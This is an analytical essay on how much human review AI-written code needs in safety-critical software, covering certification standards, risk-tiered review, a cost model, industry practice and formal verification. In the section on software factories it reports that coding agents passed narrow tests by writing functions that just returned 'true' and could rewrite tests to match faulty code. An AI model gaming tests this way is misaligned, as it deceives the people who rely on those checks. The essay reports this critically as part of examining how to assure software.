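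TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its own requirements. Probably no one could write that description for a general-purpose language model, because nobody specified its behaviour function by function. TQL-5 looks more attainable, because the manufacturer has to state what the tool must do on the project and show that it does it, but doesn't need evidence of how the supplier built it. An AI reviewer with a narrow job, such as finding places where the program ignores an error code, might qualify. The supplier would have to keep the model fixed, though, because evidence about one version is only weak evidence about its replacement.

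Quentin Ochem of AdaCore is more pessimistic. In Embedded Computing Design's *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (2026), Ochem argues that an AI agent can't sign off certification evidence because its outputs are probabilistic and hard to trace. Ochem favours combining AI with conventional static analysis, which AdaCore sells. The argument about sign-off is sound on accountability, but it doesn't rule out including a model's findings in the evidence a person signs.

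The previous section compared AI assistants with compilers, whose output engineers rarely read. At Level A in aviation, however, the manufacturer must separately verify any machine code the compiler adds that can't be traced to the source.

Engineers also use an older kind of code generator that works much like a compiler. According to MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes coding rules for embedded systems, an engineer draws the control system as a diagram in a program such as Simulink and simulates it, and the generator translates the diagram into C. ISO 26262 lets the team run its unit tests on the diagram. It also requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the diagram and the generated code the same inputs and compare the results.

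Back-to-back testing works because the diagram already determines what the code should do. A plain-English request to an AI can't be run as a simulation, so there is nothing to compare the code with unless somebody builds a separate model.

MISRA relaxes some of its coding rules for code from model-based generators. Its 2025 rules for C don't extend this exception to AI-written code, which developers should treat like handwritten code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*. Parasoft, which sells tools for checking the rules, says this is because AI-written code lacks the deterministic guarantees that come with model-based generators.

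One of the relaxed rules is that programmers shouldn't use names that differ only in characters that look alike, such as the letter l and the digit 1. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the tool supplier Perforce explains that such rules don't apply to automatically generated code, which no human reads or modifies. Under the 2025 guidelines they do apply to AI-written code, which makes sense only if somebody will read it.

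### What regulators have said about AI coding tools

EASA's statement on tools is one paragraph of its conference paper and has no legal force. It does not specify what counts as full verification, and it covers AI tools in general, so a company that wants to use a coding agent would still have to settle the details with the agency.

EASA's main rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, covers AI that helps to fly aircraft, control traffic or carry out other regulated aviation work. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, slides from November 2025, lists AI-based tools as a separate strand. EASA published its first proposal under RMT.0742 in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Using an AI assistant to write conventional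 flight software doesn't in itself bring that software under a framework for AI-based systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied to the agency's own employees and contractors and had a cancellation date of March 2026. For manufacturers, the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular on aircraft designs produced with AI. In *BWB and AI*, the firm expects the FAA to treat AI output as ordinary design data that must meet existing safety requirements. This is one firm's interpretation and concerns aircraft design in general, but it agrees with EASA's approach to tools.

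In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment in August 2026 on devices that contain generative AI. The accompanying discussion paper isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It suggests grading such devices partly by how independently they act. That criterion doesn't apply to a pacemaker program that an engineer wrote with AI help. For such programs, BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* advises manufacturers that they are still shipping conventional software and must show control of their process under IEC 62304. BioT is an industry supplier, so its advice has no official authority.

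The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles in 2024, but these too mainly concern AI systems that carry out tasks in nuclear applications. For cars, MISRA has a direct rule on AI-written code, but it is an industry consortium and can't compel anyone to follow the rule.

More specific rules are coming. Charrier lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard on functional safety and AI, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such rules are final, it is safest for manufacturers to assume that AI-written code must pass every check required of handwritten code at the safety level already assigned to its function.

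### The AUMOVIO pilot

Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO built an assistant to try to fit AI into this kind of process. Zinovyeva and colleagues gave it three tools. *Generate* writes a function from its specification, *edit* revises existing code, and *verify* checks code against a set of rules. Most coding agents decide when to run a check, but this assistant also lets developers run *verify* on any code at any time, because a model that has just written a function is a poor judge of whether that function needs scrutiny.

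The researchers argue that this preserves independence. It does take the decision to check away from the model, but a developer who requests a function and then runs *verify* on it is still checking their own submission. Where a DO-178C objective requires independence, someone else would have to examine the function.

The team drew more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production software and held back 822 for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B then wrote their own versions from the same specifications. The researchers tried Qwen3-32B both with detailed prompts alone and after further training on AUMOVIO's code. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might score differently.

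Every AI configuration had fewer violations than AUMOVIO's engineers on both sets of C rules. On the architecture rules, the engineers averaged 2.20 violations per function, while the best configuration averaged 0.54. As with the coding rules described earlier, the models had fewer violations because they repeated checks that engineers knew to be unnecessary. The extra checks use memory and make the code's running time harder to work out, which can matter a great deal in a brake controller.

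The researchers didn't compile or unit-test the generated functions, or confirm that they met their requirements. So the engine-speed function, which is classified as ASIL D in the example specification, could have scored perfectly even with its limit mistyped as 8,000.

In the survey that closed the two-week pilot, the nine developers named *verify* most often as their most-used tool, but only narrowly. It received four selections, against three each for *generate* and *edit*, and developers could choose more than one. The researchers kept no usage logs that could show which tool was used most. The developers also used *verify* on human-written code, which is better evidence that they valued it, since a tool that only generated code couldn't have met that need.

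The developers rated their experience at 3.89 out of 5 on average. Six of the eight who answered preferred the versions that relied on prompts. Some of those versions responded in 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained ones took 85 to 94 seconds, so speed may explain the preference better than code quality does. The developers didn't take the good rule scores as proof of good code. Two said the output followed their rules only sometimes, and one said it never did.

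Zinovyeva and colleagues conclude that pattern checkers are useful as a quick filter before a developer submits code, but that qualified engineers must still review everything the assistant produces. They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family could miss the same defect.

### Whether the processes reduce failures

Everything so far assumes that meeting the standards makes software safer. Engineers disagree about how well anyone has shown that.

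Pothon defends the aviation standard, arguing that its previous version, DO-178B, struck an appropriate balance between the effort of complying and the resulting confidence in the software. In Pothon's view, this is why the committee that revised it aimed not to make it stricter. Airlines' safety record lends this some support. Since DO-178B came out in 1992, investigators have very rarely blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that departed from its own requirements.

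But airliners also have backup computers, trained pilots, strict maintenance and a system for learning from incidents. No airline flies a comparable fleet with software built outside the standard, so nobody can separate the standard's contribution to safety from that of the other safeguards. Following the standard's process also gives limited protection against a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did largely what its designers had specified.

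*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that more data were needed on software failures and on how well different development methods work. MISRA, one of the standards' publishers, states that following its guidelines "does not in itself ensure error-free robust software".

Comparing software at different levels wouldn't settle the dispute. Level A programs may have fewer failures than Level C programs because of the extra independent checks, or because companies give them to their best engineers and keep them simple. There is better evidence for some of the individual objectives. Jones's figures suggest that inspections find a large share of defects, but they don't show how much the other objectives add, or whether the complete set reduces failures to the rates regulators want.

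This uncertainty matters more when AI writes the code. The safety record comes almost entirely from software that people wrote slowly and came to know well in the process. None of the 71 objectives measures that knowledge. If some of the benefit came from it, a team using AI agents could meet every objective and still produce less safe software than the record suggests.

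## Dividing review by consequence and audience

Safety standards specify which checks a brake controller needs, but not how many hours a person should spend reading a change to it. They also barely apply to many of the log viewers and dashboards that engineers write around the controller. Engineers who want to scale review to consequence and audience apply the same rule to all of this code. They put expert attention where a mistake would seriously harm people who can't protect themselves, and give the rest little or none.

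### Judging a change by what could go wrong

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that how much review a change needs depends mostly on its "blast radius", meaning what happens when the code breaks. Osmani also considers how long the code will be in use and how many people will have to understand it. A prototype due to be thrown away next week scores low on all three. Code lifetime matters a great deal for medical implants because a pacemaker can stay in a patient for ten years, and someone may have to diagnose a change that long after it was made.

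In *I still care about the code*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, Birgitta Böckeler (2025) weighs the impact of something going wrong, its probability, and its detectability, the chance of catching the problem. Suppose one defect in a patient monitor blanks the screen, which a nurse would see at once, and another displays an oxygen level a few points too high, which looks normal. Either could leave a sick patient untreated, but the second is much harder to catch, so code that could contain it needs closer review.

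The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much review a change needs. A post on the community site of the IET, a British professional body for engineers, describes a small change that makes a program retry a payment when the payment provider doesn't answer. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but if the provider took the money and the confirmation was lost, the retry may charge the customer twice. The post advises reviewers to start with what happens if the change is wrong, because a one-line edit to access permissions can need more scrutiny than a long documentation update.

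That advice conflicts with one of Osmani's own examples. Osmani would give a configuration change a linter (a program that flags suspicious patterns) and a quick look. Code that handles payments would get type checks, tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system. The lighter review is sensible for a configuration file that sets a website's colours, but an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, might also keep its maximum rate in a configuration file. Changing that rate from 100 to 1,000 millilitres an hour could kill somebody.

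For code that matters, Edward Yang proposes in *Vibe Coding Design Study* that AI-written code should be indistinguishable from what the programmer would have written by hand. Yang compares such code to a mathematical proof, which people seldom understand until they have worked through the steps themselves, and recommends steering the AI closely as it writes. When less is at stake, the programmer can check only the overall design, or try out the feature without reading the code.

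Yang's standard ensures that the author understands the code, but it doesn't protect against the author's mistakes. A programmer who wrongly believes that the pump's limit is 1,000 will accept that number from an AI, just as they would have typed it by hand, so high-stakes code still needs an independent reviewer.

### Who bears the harm, who notices and who can undo it

The same defect can be trivial or fatal depending on the audience. Suppose four programs use a function that drops the decimal point and reads 1.5 as 15.

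| Program | Who bears the harm | Who would notice | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A script that charts its author's running distances | The author | The author, on seeing a 15-kilometre run that never happened | The author, in minutes |
| An internal tool that shows engineers how long each test took | Colleagues, who may look for a fault that doesn't exist | A colleague, probably within days | The tool's owner, by restoring the old version |
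| A public service that charges $15 for a $1.50 ticket | Thousands of customers | Customers who check their statements | The company, with refunds |
| An infusion pump that delivers 15 millilitres an hour instead of 1.5 | A patient | A nurse, if one checks in time | Possibly nobody |

Unlike someone who runs a script they wrote, a patient didn't choose the pump's software, can't inspect it, and may be unconscious while it runs.

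The risk of changing an internal tool is easy to misjudge. Yang considers tlparse, which turns logs from a machine-learning compiler into web pages, generally low-stakes because it has no side effects and anyone can in principle go back to an older version. But engineers across Meta rely on it, sometimes to diagnose serious failures in live systems. New versions reach them automatically, and most don't know how to run an old one. A car maker's log viewer could similarly matter more than it appears. If engineers use it to decide whether they have fixed a braking fault, and it hides a warning, they could put a faulty car back on the road.

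An audience can also grow while the code stays the same. Osmani warns that developers rarely notice when a personal project gains users, and keep their old habits for a few months too long. A nurse might ask an AI for a script that converts drug doses, check each answer by hand, and then share the script with colleagues who don't check its answers. The level of review that was enough for the nurse is too little for the ward, so teams have to reconsider it when the users change as well as when the code does.

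### How many hours a change deserves

A simple model shows how review time should grow with harm. Its numbers are assumptions for illustration:

- p = 0.05 is the chance that a change contains a serious defect.
- H is the average harm, in dollars, if that defect reaches use.
- b = 0.5 is the chance that later safeguards, such as system tests, catch a defect that the reviewer missed.
- D = 0.6 is the most that review can catch: the reviewer would never find the other 40% of such defects, however long they read.
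- k = 1 per hour is the speed at which the reviewer finds what they are able to find.
- c = $150 is the cost of an hour of review.

After t hours, the reviewer has caught the defect with probability D(1 − e^(−kt)). That comes to 38% after one hour, 52% after two and 57% after three, because the easy problems turn up first. The total expected cost is the cost of the review plus the expected harm from a defect that gets past both the reviewer and the later safeguards:

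ct + pH(1 − b)[1 − D(1 − e^(−kt))]

More review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best time to stop:

t = (1/k) ln(pH(1 − b)Dk / c)

If the result is negative, the best time is zero.

| Harm if the defect reaches use | Best review time | Cost of that review | Expected harm with no review | Expected harm left by unlimited review |
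| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 0 hours | $0 | $50 | $20 |
| $1 million | 4.6 hours | $690 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| $100 million | 9.2 hours | $1,380 | $2.5 million | $1 million |

With these numbers, review starts to pay for itself when the harm exceeds $10,000. Above that, each tenfold increase in harm adds only 2.3 hours. The harm in the last row is 100 times that in the row above, but the best review time only doubles, because by then the reviewer has found almost everything they can. Even unlimited review leaves a 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1% chance that a defect escapes, which is an expected loss of $1 million when the harm is $100 million.

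More hours from the same reader can't reduce that $1 million, so a team has to add other kinds of safeguards. A second reviewer who finds 60% of what the first one missed would cut it to $400,000, for about $1,400 of reading. But the second reading won't help if neither reviewer knows that the pump must stop when air enters the line, because neither will notice that the code lacks this check. Better testing on real hardware might raise b from 0.5 to 0.9, which would leave $200,000 with one reviewer. A mechanical valve that limits the dose, reducing the possible harm from $100 million to $1 million, would leave $10,000.

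Yang similarly suggests restructuring ordinary software projects so that less depends on them. For example, a team can keep experimental features separate from stable ones or let users return to an earlier version. Applying the same idea, a car maker could prevent the log viewer from sending commands to the brakes.

The hours in the table suit a change of perhaps 200 lines. If a change is ten times as long and the reviewer finds defects a tenth as fast, the best time in the last row rises from 9.2 hours to 69, even if the longer change is no more likely to contain a defect. Real reviewers won't follow such a smooth curve, but anyone who lacks necessary knowledge will eventually stop finding more defects, however long they review.

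### Where expected cost is the wrong measure

The model treats harm as a sum of money to weigh against the reviewer's wages. That is reasonable for a ticket seller, which pays for both the review and the refunds. A pump manufacturer pays for the review but the patient suffers the overdose, so a manufacturer that counts only its likely legal costs will set H too low and review too little.

Even when every death is counted at full value, comparing defects by their monetary cost ignores whether the harm can be undone. US transport officials have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million when they compare costs and benefits. At that value, a defect that kills one patient is as bad as one that overcharges a million customers by $13 each, even though the company can refund the customers.

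Safety regulators often set a limit on the risk to each person before they consider cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a worker's risk of death should not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public exposed to an imposed risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit for workers is higher because they have some choice about the job and benefit from it directly. Even below the limit, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The aviation target of one flight-control failure in a billion hours is a similar limit, but it applies to the failure of a system rather than the risk to one person.

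Under a limit on risk, the team must decide whether it may release the change at all, rather than only how much review is worth paying for. Suppose a pump manufacturer decides that no change may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of putting a potentially fatal defect into use. In the model, even unlimited review leaves a 1 in 100 chance, which is a thousand times too high. To meet the limit, later safeguards would have to catch 99.95% of the defects that reach them, compared with the 50% assumed above. If the manufacturer can't show that they do, it should hold the change back even when the expected costs favour releasing it.

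Limits also protect small audiences. ISO 26262 ignores how many cars carry a system, although fleet size strongly affects expected cost. A brake defect in five million family cars threatens 10,000 times as many people as the same defect in 500 sports cars, which adds 9.2 hours to the best review time. That is a good reason to review the family car's software beyond the minimum, but not to lower the minimum for the sports car, whose drivers face the same danger each time they brake.

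Somebody also has to accept whatever risk remains, and the IET post raises the question of who has the authority to do so. The author of a personal script can accept it alone. For a pump, the decision needs a named person who is responsible for the product's safety and has the power to delay a release. It shouldn't rest with the programmer who wants the change merged, or with a reviewer who has twenty other changes waiting.

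### How organisations sort changes

The IET post proposes three tiers of review. Low-risk edits get a light review. Medium-risk changes need meaningful tests, written assumptions, a rollback plan and a reviewer who knows that part of the system. High-risk changes need evidence proportionate to the possible harm, such as a review by someone responsible for the affected system, a gradual release or an alarm that would reveal a failure. Changes involving payments, permissions, data deletion or irreversible operations start in the medium or high tier.

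The author may propose a tier but usually wants the change merged quickly, so code owners, the engineers responsible for a particular part of the code, can raise the tier. Kamalı and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with "fast lanes" for low-risk changes and explicit sign-off by code owners for risky ones, but warn that a dangerous change could end up in a fast lane.

Meta has automated much of this sorting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which scores how likely a change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage. A change with a low enough score can go in without a person reading it first if it also passes fixed rules and an AI review. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For AI-generated changes, the cut-off is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from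 a preset prompt with a strong safety record. Each of these prompts covers one kind of task, such as removing unused code, and loses its eligibility if its changes have caused an incident in the past 60 days.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This is weak evidence that skipping human review is safe, because RADAR accepts only changes that look harmless, and those would probably have caused few incidents with human review too.

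The score also predicts the likelihood of an incident, not its severity. Meta accounts for severity mainly through the fixed rules, which exclude code covered by US financial-reporting law and code that requires additional reviews. Meta can also reverse a bad change quickly. A pacemaker manufacturer can't rely on that, so it would be unwise to copy Meta's thresholds.

Elsewhere, individual reviewers do much of the sorting themselves. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of the 616 who answered a question about managing their attention, 36% assessed a change's risk to decide how closely to read it, and 57% were selective about what they looked at in it. Some companies add a second reader for high-risk changes. Half of the 203 developers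 in the survey by Wu and colleagues required extra human review for such changes.

Amazon reportedly went further after a series of outages in March 2026. According to the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the claim. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It acknowledged that one outage involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, but said that none involved AI-written code.

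*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal draft prepared for a meeting about the outages named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting. This suggests that some people at Amazon were worried about AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't confirm the sign-off rule, which remains disputed.

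Amazon's denial concerned rules for people who use AI, but a separate measure applied to critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, drawing on accounts of internal documents, describes stricter review for about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Engineers changing those systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon had reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages.

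None of these systems is safety-critical, but the episode illustrates a weakness in rules based on who wrote the code. A rule for AI-written code wouldn't have covered the one outage that Amazon linked to AI, because an engineer had acted on the tool's advice. Rules for critical systems apply whether the mistake comes from an AI, a person or an old wiki page.

### Who pays for the review

The model treats the review and the harm as if one party bore both. In a real team, AI saves the author time but may take more of the reviewer's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. The same share said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-authored ones became common.

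Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a pull request looks finished but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. One respondent objected to authors saving ten minutes by using up an hour of the reviewer's time. If authors don't have to do that extra work themselves, they have little reason to stop submitting such changes, and reviewers lose hours they could have spent on the brake controller.

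Many respondents try to shift work back to the author. Before starting a review, 67% wanted the automated tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About half were more likely to postpone or skip very large changes that the author hadn't broken into parts.

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents which team rule they would change. In a third of the 171 usable answers, respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. In another 15%, they wanted particular kinds of change to go to the people responsible for that area. For a pump, an author might have to state the requirement, the hazard if the code is wrong, and the test that simulates that hazard. This raises k in the model, because the reviewer spends less of each hour working out what the change is for.

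### Whether AI authorship should raise the tier

Osmani recommends setting the review tier by risk rather than by author. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey considered both risk and author. They rated how likely they were to accept eight types of change without further explanation, assuming the automated tests had passed. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

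| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Code in which several tasks run at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |

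The type of change affected acceptance much more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Acceptance of human-authored changes ranged from 86% for cleanup to 8% for security code, a difference of 78 percentage points, while the largest difference between human and AI authorship was 33 points. The authorship gaps are probably too large, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat them as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

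The largest gap was for restructuring, where the author claims that the code's behavior hasn't changed and the tests may not be thorough enough to reveal a change. With a human author, a reviewer may take that claim partly on trust. For the riskiest types of change, respondents wanted an explanation from almost everyone. These opinions about what reviewers would accept don't establish which changes are more dangerous.

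Some evidence suggests that AI-written changes contain more problems. Osmani cites a comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, of 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. The AI-assisted ones had about 1.7 times as many issues. An issue isn't necessarily a dangerous defect, but if the same ratio applied to dangerous defects, p would rise from 0.05 to 0.085. The best review time would then increase by only 32 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours if the harm were ten times greater. The harm that review can't prevent would rise by 70%, from $1 million to $1.7 million in the most serious case. For dangerous code, a less reliable author is therefore more a reason to strengthen later safeguards than to review for longer.

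AI authorship may do more damage by slowing reviewers down. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that reviewers usually know a colleague's strengths and can ask why a line looks odd. They have neither advantage with a language model, and its code looks the same whether the model's confidence was high or low. If this halved the speed at which reviewers find defects, the best review time for the $1 million change would rise from 4.6 to 7.8 hours.

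Much of that loss is avoidable if someone who understands the change is available to answer questions. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that every pull request now needed the scrutiny once given to an intern's, because they could no longer tell from a colleague's good record how much care had gone into the code. Another found it useful to know that AI had written a whole change, because it prompted them to ask whether the change was right at all. But some interviewees found labels for AI-written code unhelpful or hard to apply. In the survey, 26% of developers chose more context about the author's intent as one of their two most helpful strategies, while 10% chose more context about how the change was made and how well the author understood it.

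Meta's thresholds are evidence against any simple rule about AI. They let through a larger share of AI-generated changes than of human-written ones, presumably because the AI sources do narrow, repetitive tasks and have track records that Meta can monitor. A team has much more evidence for judging an agent that removes unused code every day than one that is writing its first dose calculation.

A general rule that raised the tier for AI-written code would also be hard to enforce. Developers often combine autocompleted lines, chat answers and their own edits in one function, and reviewers can't reliably tell which is which. If declaring AI use meant a week's delay, some developers would stop declaring it. A more practical rule would set the tier by consequence and audience, then raise it when the submitter can't explain the change or when nothing is known about how well the person or tool that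 wrote it handles that kind of task. Developers should still declare AI use, because it helps reviewers decide what to look for, but the declaration alone shouldn't delay a harmless change.

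## The case for replacing human reading with proofs, tests and AI reviewers

Scaling review to the consequences of failure means that people still read the most dangerous code. Some engineers think that is exactly the code that should not depend on a human reader. On Capers Jones's figures, even formal inspection missed more than a third of defects, and careful reading is slow. Approvals also go out of date quickly. If an agent edits a function the day after it was approved, somebody has to read it again. A test suite or a proof checker can run after every edit and works the same way on the last file as on the first. AI reviewers are less consistent, since the same model may comment differently on the same change, but they are cheap enough to run on everything.

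People who hold this view still want human judgement, but earlier in the process. They would rather spend an hour getting a requirement right than reading code, because a better requirement improves every version of the code that an agent later writes to meet it, while a review improves only one.

### A parser whose owner rarely reads it

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser that breaks bash and PowerShell commands into their grammatical parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations, then compares those parts with patterns its user has already approved. If the parser gets a command wrong, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. Even so, Stannard rarely reads the parser's code, which AI agents write.

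Stannard gives three properties that make this possible:

- The job is narrow. The parser works out how a command is built and leaves Netclaw to decide whether to run it. When a command is too complex to analyse, the parser gives up and warns Netclaw.
- Checking is cheap. Stannard built a collection of thousands of commands, many from real use, and the parser gets through them in under a minute. After a change, it runs on the whole collection again.
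- Failures come back fast. Stannard also develops Netclaw, tries new versions of the parser there, and adds any command that goes wrong to the collection.

With all this in place, Stannard left OpenAI's coding agent Codex working on the parser for about two and a half days. Stannard still writes specifications, reads the guide for developers who use the parser, and checks whether Netclaw requests unnecessary approvals. Stannard thinks people should read most AI-written code, because most software lacks the three properties.

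This process is testing, because the collection holds only thousands of the unlimited number of commands people can write. Stannard calls it verification because it tries to be exhaustive. The first two properties would suit an infusion pump, whose dose limiter has a narrow job and can stop and sound an alarm when something looks wrong. The third is a problem because Netclaw's users reveal missing cases by running into them, which on a pump would mean a patient getting the wrong dose.

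### Factories with the lights off

Some companies want to build all their software without anyone reading the code. Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* describes a "dark" factory as one that ships code no human has read and only machines have checked. The name, like its synonym "lights-off", comes from robot-run factories that need no lighting. Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming puts the dark factory at the top, two levels above a developer who reviews code full-time (summarised in Willison, 2026).

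*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes StrongDM's attempt to build software under rules that forbid humans to write or review code. At first, the agents passed narrow tests by writing functions that simply returned "true", and McCarthy warns that an agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. It runs thousands of these an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user.

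Keeping the checks away from the agent that writes the code is a sensible way to make them independent. But a satisfaction rate is a poor guide to a pump's safety. If 999 of 1,000 simulated infusions go well, engineers need to know what happened in the other one, and a rarer failure may never appear in the simulations. McCarthy gives no figures for defects that reached customers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that StrongDM makes security software, where a missed defect could let an intruder in.

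In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on open-source changes and found that even the best missed more than a quarter of known defects. They concluded that the evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow, low-consequence changes.

### The compiler comparison

Advocates ask why people should read a language model's output when they rarely read a compiler's. The earlier answer was that an English request specifies much less than source code does, and the history of compilers shows how much this matters.

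In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published a study of C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

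One of them was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source requires. Csmith exposed bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed them, CompCert was the only compiler in which the Utah team found no wrong-code errors, in about six processor-years of testing.

So engineers had been trusting compilers with serious defects, but because the input language was defined, researchers could find those defects and, in CompCert's case, prove that most of them were absent. English isn't defined in that way. Suppose two models receive the request "limit the dose to the maximum". One writes code that delivers the maximum when a nurse asks for more, and the other writes code that stops the pump and sounds an alarm. Both have done what the request asked, and a reviewer can't tell which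 is right by comparing the programs.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found the same problem in CLEVER, a benchmark that scores AI-written specifications on whether they are logically equivalent to reference versions. The scores became unreliable when the two specifications captured different but defensible readings of the same English. A team that wants to treat a model like a compiler has to give it input as exact as a programming language, such as a formal specification.

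### Proving a dose limiter

Consider a function in an infusion pump that receives the rate a nurse has requested and the maximum for the drug, and returns the rate at which the pump should run. Both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, in tenths of a millilitre an hour. A proof takes four steps:

1. Somebody writes the specification: output ≤ maximum.
2. An AI writes the code: if the request is greater than the maximum, return the maximum; otherwise, return the request.
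3. A verification tool follows each path through the code and works out what must be true there. On the first path the output is the maximum, so the tool needs maximum ≤ maximum. On the second the output is the request, so it needs request ≤ maximum.
4. A solver or proof checker confirms both statements. The first is always true. The second holds because the program takes that path only when the request is not greater than the maximum.

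The proof covers all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs. If the AI had written "less than" instead of "greater than", the proof would have failed, and the tool could have produced a counterexample, such as a request of 110 with a maximum of 100.

Suppose the AI writes a function that ignores its inputs and always returns zero. This function also meets the specification, because zero never exceeds the maximum, but the patient gets no drug.

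A second requirement, that output = request whenever request ≤ maximum, rules out the zero function, because a request of 50 with a maximum of 100 has to return 50. But if the nurse requests 150, the specification still allows any output from 0 to 100. The pump could deliver the maximum, or it could stop and sound an alarm because the nurse has probably mistyped. Somebody who knows how nurses use pumps has to choose, since an AI could prove that code for either behaviour meets the specification.

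Automated systems do produce proofs with this little content. For *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues rebuilt an earlier AI pipeline that writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no formal statement of what the output should be. The verifier had checked other properties, such as whether the programs would finish running. Many of the programs may still have been correct, but the acceptance rate was not evidence that they were. The researchers' own pipeline required every verified function to refer to a specification, and 11 to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

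### From 20 person-years to 102 days

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most projects. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls memory and hardware for every other program. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the kernel's developers linked an abstract specification to a more detailed one, and the detailed one to the C code. By 2009 they had proved about 8,700 lines of C. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including nine on reusable tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, after testing had found 16.

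Early in 2026, verifying systems software still looked hard for AI. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) includes a typical seL4 theorem that language models couldn't prove, even after several rounds of correction. By autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify a complete kernel in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

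Kaashoek and Zeldovich's kernel, xv6, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It runs on several processor cores at once, so events can happen in an enormous number of orders. Their proof covers all of them, as well as power cuts at any moment. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for every line of the kernel, but nobody had to read it because a proof checker called Rocq confirmed each step. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The theorem is about the finished machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler either.

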